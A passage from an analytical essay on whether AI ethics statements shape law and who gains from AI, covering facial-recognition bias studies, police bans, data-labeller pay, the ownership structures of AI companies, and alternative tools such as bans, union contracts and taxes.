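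A better study would compare topics over time. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered labelling AI-made images, for example, but not programs that score tenants. If promises displace law, state bills on labelling should have done worse after that month than before it, relative to bills on tenant scoring. The study would still have to allow for events that affected only one topic, such as an election scandal over faked images. Duball reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which the promises hardly address. This fits displacement, but it also fits the simpler explanation that voters encounter chatbots more often than the dangers the promises do address, such as biological weapons.

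California's record is ambiguous. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not argue that companies' promises were enough. In 2025 he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

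Several companies had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law clearly turned a promise into a duty. But the companies still write the frameworks, and they can change them as long as they publish the new version and their reasons. The law also omits the audits that the vetoed bill would have required, which six companies have now voluntarily promised the White House. People who think ethics statements prepare the way for law can cite the fines, while those who think the statements displace law can cite the missing audits.

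Comparisons between countries could include Canada and South Korea, which had a similar mix of promises and bills. Canada published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, to apply until Parliament passed a pending AI bill, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In South Korea, companies from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in May 2024, and the legislature passed a general AI law that December. In both countries, as in California, researchers could search committee minutes, lobbying letters and drafts for signs that a promise had changed someone's mind. They would have evidence of displacement if a legislator told colleagues to wait because companies were already dealing with the problem, and of preparation if a legislator copied a company's commitment into a bill and added a fine.

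## Who gains from AI, and do ethics statements affect it?

A law that turns a company's safety promise into a duty can make AI safer without changing who profits from it or who decides where to use it. In *Don't ask if AI is good or fair*, a one-page essay in Nature, Kalluri (2020) argued that almost any system can pass as "good" or "fair", so people should ask how it shifts power. AI researchers mostly try to give accurate information to decision-makers such as police forces, banks and employers, and do much less for the people the information describes. Kalluri wanted those people to help shape AI projects and to be able to investigate, contest and even dismantle a system.

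Her question covers what a test for bias misses, but the answer isn't enough to decide whether a system is worth having. A program that finds hidden income shifts power to the tax office, and many critics of big companies would welcome that. A program that finds tumours may hardly shift power at all and still save lives.

### Money, control and useful services

People can gain money from AI, as wages, profits or dividends. They can also gain control, meaning a say in whether and how an organisation uses a system that affects them, or a useful service, such as a translation or an earlier diagnosis. People often gain one of these without the others. If a program detects a patient's cancer, the patient gains a service but earns nothing from the program and has no say over it. If a city bans facial recognition, residents gain control, but the police may miss a suspect they would otherwise have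 found.

Executives usually describe the gains from AI in terms of the services it provides, while their critics look at who gets the money and control. Both sides can therefore cite true figures without answering each other.

### Better accuracy for whom?

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. This gap would have been hard to notice with two existing collections of test photographs, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

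These programs guessed people's sex rather than identifying them, so the figures aren't error rates for police searches. Buolamwini and Gebru did discuss policing, though, citing research showing that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and to run searches on their faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that compare faces and found that many wrongly matched black and Asian faces far more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often.

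All three companies responded by releasing more accurate versions of their programs within seven months. In August 2018 the gap in accuracy between the groups that Microsoft's program judged most and least accurately was 1.5 percentage points, down from 20.8. Greene and colleagues noted that Microsoft presented such work as "inclusion".

The improvement was narrow. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller company, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already published tests of how well Microsoft's and Amazon's programs guessed sex, but not Clarifai's.

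| Company | Gap between best and worst group, guessing sex | Gap between best and worst group, guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Companies seem to fix the problems that outsiders measure publicly, but the sample is small, and nobody had measured the gaps by age before the earlier tests.

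Nabil Hassein, a software developer who wants to abolish the police, had objected to this kind of fix before Gender Shades appeared. He had heard Buolamwini describe putting on a white mask so that a program would detect her face, and he sympathised. But in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017), he asked "whose interests would truly be served" by systems that reliably identify black people. He compared the problem to colour film, which manufacturers designed for light skin and improved mainly because furniture makers and chocolate sellers wanted dark tones to show up in their advertisements. The likely customers for better facial recognition included the police, who had already used the technology in Baltimore to identify people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray. The sociologist Alondra Nelson likewise warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance systems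 with "justice and equality".

Both sides can be right about the same improvement. For example, suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people a day in a mostly black district, including 20 on a watch list.

| | Old program, one day a month | Better program, one day a month | Better program, every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned in a month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Correct alerts | 10 | 19 | 570 |
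| Wrong alerts | 100 | 10 | 300 |

If the police keep using the program once a month, they stop 90 fewer innocent people and find nine more of the people they are looking for. That is the argument for calling the fix justice. Hassein would ask who wrote the list, because if the 20 people on it had organised a protest, the better program would have exposed nine more of them.

Making the program more accurate may do harm, even with a list of violent criminals. When the police had to check 110 alerts to find ten people, the cameras may not have been worth running more than once a month. With 29 alerts for 19 people, they are worth running every day, and wrong alerts then triple from 100 a month to about 300.

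Hassein's argument has a weak point, because a program that is bad at recognising black faces both misses people and picks out the wrong ones, and several black men in the United States have been jailed as a result. But better software won't prevent every such arrest. McConvey (2026) writes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, treated the program's suggestions as sufficient grounds for an arrest when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

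The researchers who measured the bias came to share some of Hassein's doubts. Raji and colleagues, including the two researchers who wrote Gender Shades, warn that testing a program can make a harmful use look normal. Several American bills would have made a good test result a condition for approving facial recognition. Making the programs more accurate also requires images of more people's faces. IBM built a more diverse collection from photographs on Flickr, without the consent of the people in them. The AI Now Institute reports that data collectors offered black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces.

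### What companies and cities did next

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its program for a year to give Congress time to pass rules, Fortune (2020) reported. Microsoft followed, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*. When no federal rules appeared, Amazon extended its ban indefinitely. A plaintiff alleged that Amazon broke the ban by selling the service to British police, according to Biometric Update.

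The timing suggests the companies' principles weren't the main cause. IBM and Microsoft had endorsed the Vatican's principles for AI in February (ITPro, *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech*), and those principles hadn't changed by June. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) credits pressure from researchers, protesters and the companies' own staff. If that is right, research that began by measuring accuracy also helped people who wanted the sales to stop.

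Not all of the cities' bans have lasted. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and reversed the ban in July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition*. The same year, Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, added live facial recognition to its network of cameras on private property. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Project NOLA uses about 200 cameras to search for roughly 250 people, some of whom the police want and others whom the founder tracks on his own initiative.

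The city's police chief paused the live alerts in April 2025 because they might break local law, but the organisation still sends the police "unsolicited" tips. The council considered approving the arrangement, and ACLU staff report that it declined. A bar owner who hosts a camera told NPR that he feels safer. He can unplug the camera if he changes his mind, but people walking past have no such choice. A visitor from Houston objected that voters can at least hold a city government responsible for who is on the list.

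During an immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026, federal agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they met and search government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, point out that agents don't know a stranger's immigration status before the scan, so they collect data on citizens too. Collecting this data does harm even when the software makes no mistakes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to give its facial recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported that members of Congress revived a bill in September that would stop federal agencies from using such systems without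 explicit permission from Congress.

### From conference papers to surveillance patents

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri and colleagues studied the field of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, whose uses include facial recognition. They collected more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents, then read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cited them. Clark reported in The Register that 90% of those 100 papers and 86% of those 100 patents extracted data about people. The number of papers that contributed to patents useful for surveillance rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

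The researchers also found that authors obscured the purpose of their work, for example by calling people "objects", according to Nature Asia. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, told reporters they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", LatestLY reported.

A sample of 100 papers, with a margin of error of about six points, is large enough to show that most of this research concerns people, but the implications are less clear. A driverless car must detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, so a paper can extract data about people and still protect them. The patents describe technology that someone could use for surveillance, but they don't show that anyone has. The field also grew enormously after the 1990s, and a growing field will produce more papers of almost every kind. The study supports Kalluri's earlier point about whom researchers serve, because the people in the pictures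 rarely commission the research or own the patents.

### The people who label the data

Models also depend on people to sort and describe their training examples. In *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (Hao, 2021), Kate Crawford, who studies the social costs of AI, says that AI comes partly from "human bodies laboring".

Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that. The rest had to cover taxes, Sama's other costs and its profit. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that keeps such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The filter made the service safer for users, which would be a success by the standards of most ethics statements, but some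 of the labellers said the work had traumatised them.

Labellers in rich countries can also be poorly paid. In 2025 the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, surveyed 160 labellers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The union was trying to organise these workers and the sample wasn't random, so the figures may not be typical. Some labellers earn much more. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade answers, said in 2025 that it paid about $85 an hour on average. Pay seems to depend mostly on how hard a worker is to replace.

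Few ethics statements address who gains from AI. Only six of the 84 statements in the first large review mentioned solidarity, and only one of the 200 in the second review came from Africa.

### Who owns and controls the companies

The owners of successful AI companies have gained the most money, but ownership and control don't always go together. Anthropic separated them when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders can make money but can't outvote the founders.

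Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. If they keep the pledge, they will give away a huge amount of money but hardly any control, and they will presumably choose who receives the money. The arrangement could benefit the public, because the founders could turn down profitable but dangerous work without a shareholder revolt. But the public would have to trust them to do so, because nobody outside the company could require it.

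OpenAI began as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' profits. Under the old rules, everything above that cap would have gone to the non-profit.

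Whether the non-profit gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion (the real total was different) and investors were paid first. If the company were worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now have $130 billion. If it were worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion and would now have $1.3 trillion. The new rules are better for the non-profit if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is worth more. This calculation leaves out later share sales and some extra shares that the non-profit may receive if the price rises steeply. The old caps mattered most if AI made its owners extraordinarily rich, which OpenAI's founders had worried about.

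### The benefits that reach everyone else

Far more people use AI than own any of it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and many of them pay nothing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. A student in Nairobi can now pay almost nothing for help that only well-funded laboratories could afford a few years ago.

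User numbers show that people find a service worth their time, but not how much it benefits them. Medicine provides better evidence. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet on a randomised trial of breast cancer screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without it, who detected 73.8%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. Chance could explain that difference, so the trial doesn't yet show how many women AI saved from a late diagnosis.

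Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The health service can choose whether to see more patients or employ fewer radiologists as a result. The women benefited without owning or controlling the AI, largely because Sweden offers screening to all women in the relevant age group. In a country where patients pay for their own scans, the same program might mostly help those who can afford them.

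### Has an ethics statement ever changed who gains?

To show that ethics statements have affected who gains from AI, someone would have to find a group that received more money, control or services than before, and rule out competition, protest and law as the cause. Most of the gains described above fail that test. Competition explains much of the fall in prices, a public health service brought AI to the Swedish women, and protest explains the withdrawals of 2020 better than the Vatican's principles do.

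Pay for data workers is a possible exception. In 2022 DeepMind adopted guidelines, developed with the Partnership on AI, which say that people who label its data should receive at least a local living wage. Such a promise could move money directly to workers, but showing that it did would require records of their pay before and after, and an estimate of what the company would have paid anyway to attract reliable staff.

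OpenAI's founding aim of benefiting humanity is the best candidate for an ethics statement that has affected who gains from AI. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The aim was enforceable because OpenAI had written it into the legal purpose of a charity, and state officials can stop a charity from giving away what it holds for that purpose. If the same words had appeared only on OpenAI's website, the officials would have had far less power over the plan.

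### Bans, union contracts, taxes and public ownership

People who want to change who gains from AI can also try to do it directly.

| Instrument | Example | What people gained | How the gain can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments | Control over police surveillance | Voters or councils can loosen it |
| Union contract | The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios | Studios can't require writers to use AI or use its text to cut their credit | It covers only the union's members and expires |
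| Tax | Britain's 2% tax, from 2020, on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces | Money for public spending | Companies can pass the cost on, as Amazon did to its sellers |
| Public ownership | Norway's state fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares | A share of technology companies' profits for Norwegians | Share prices can fall, and small stakes give little control |

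Each of these specifies who receives what, which ethics statements rarely do. Each also has someone who can enforce it or collect on it, such as a court, an arbitrator or a tax office. They are much harder to obtain than a statement of principles, which a company can publish quickly. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike for 148 days.

Bans and taxes can also harm other people. A ban may leave a crime unsolved, and a tax may raise the price of a service that poor people use. Bans can also be loosened later. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters backed a measure that was expected to loosen the limits on the police considerably, according to Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco*. By contrast, San Diego's council voted in November 2026 to remove its licence-plate readers after several members changed their minds, according to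 Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI warned, in a proposal quoted by VentureBeat, that gains from AI will concentrate wealth and power in a small elite unless people share them fairly. It asked the American government to invest $120 billion over ten years in education, research and new businesses. This might spread useful skills, but universities and start-ups would receive much of the money, and investment alone doesn't give anyone else a share of the profits.

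Most of these instruments also stop at national borders. The Kenyan labellers can't vote on American taxes and own no part of Norway's fund. A union is more achievable, and in May 2023 more than 150 African content moderators and data workers voted in Nairobi to form one. To win higher pay, they will need a way to stop their clients from moving the work to another country.
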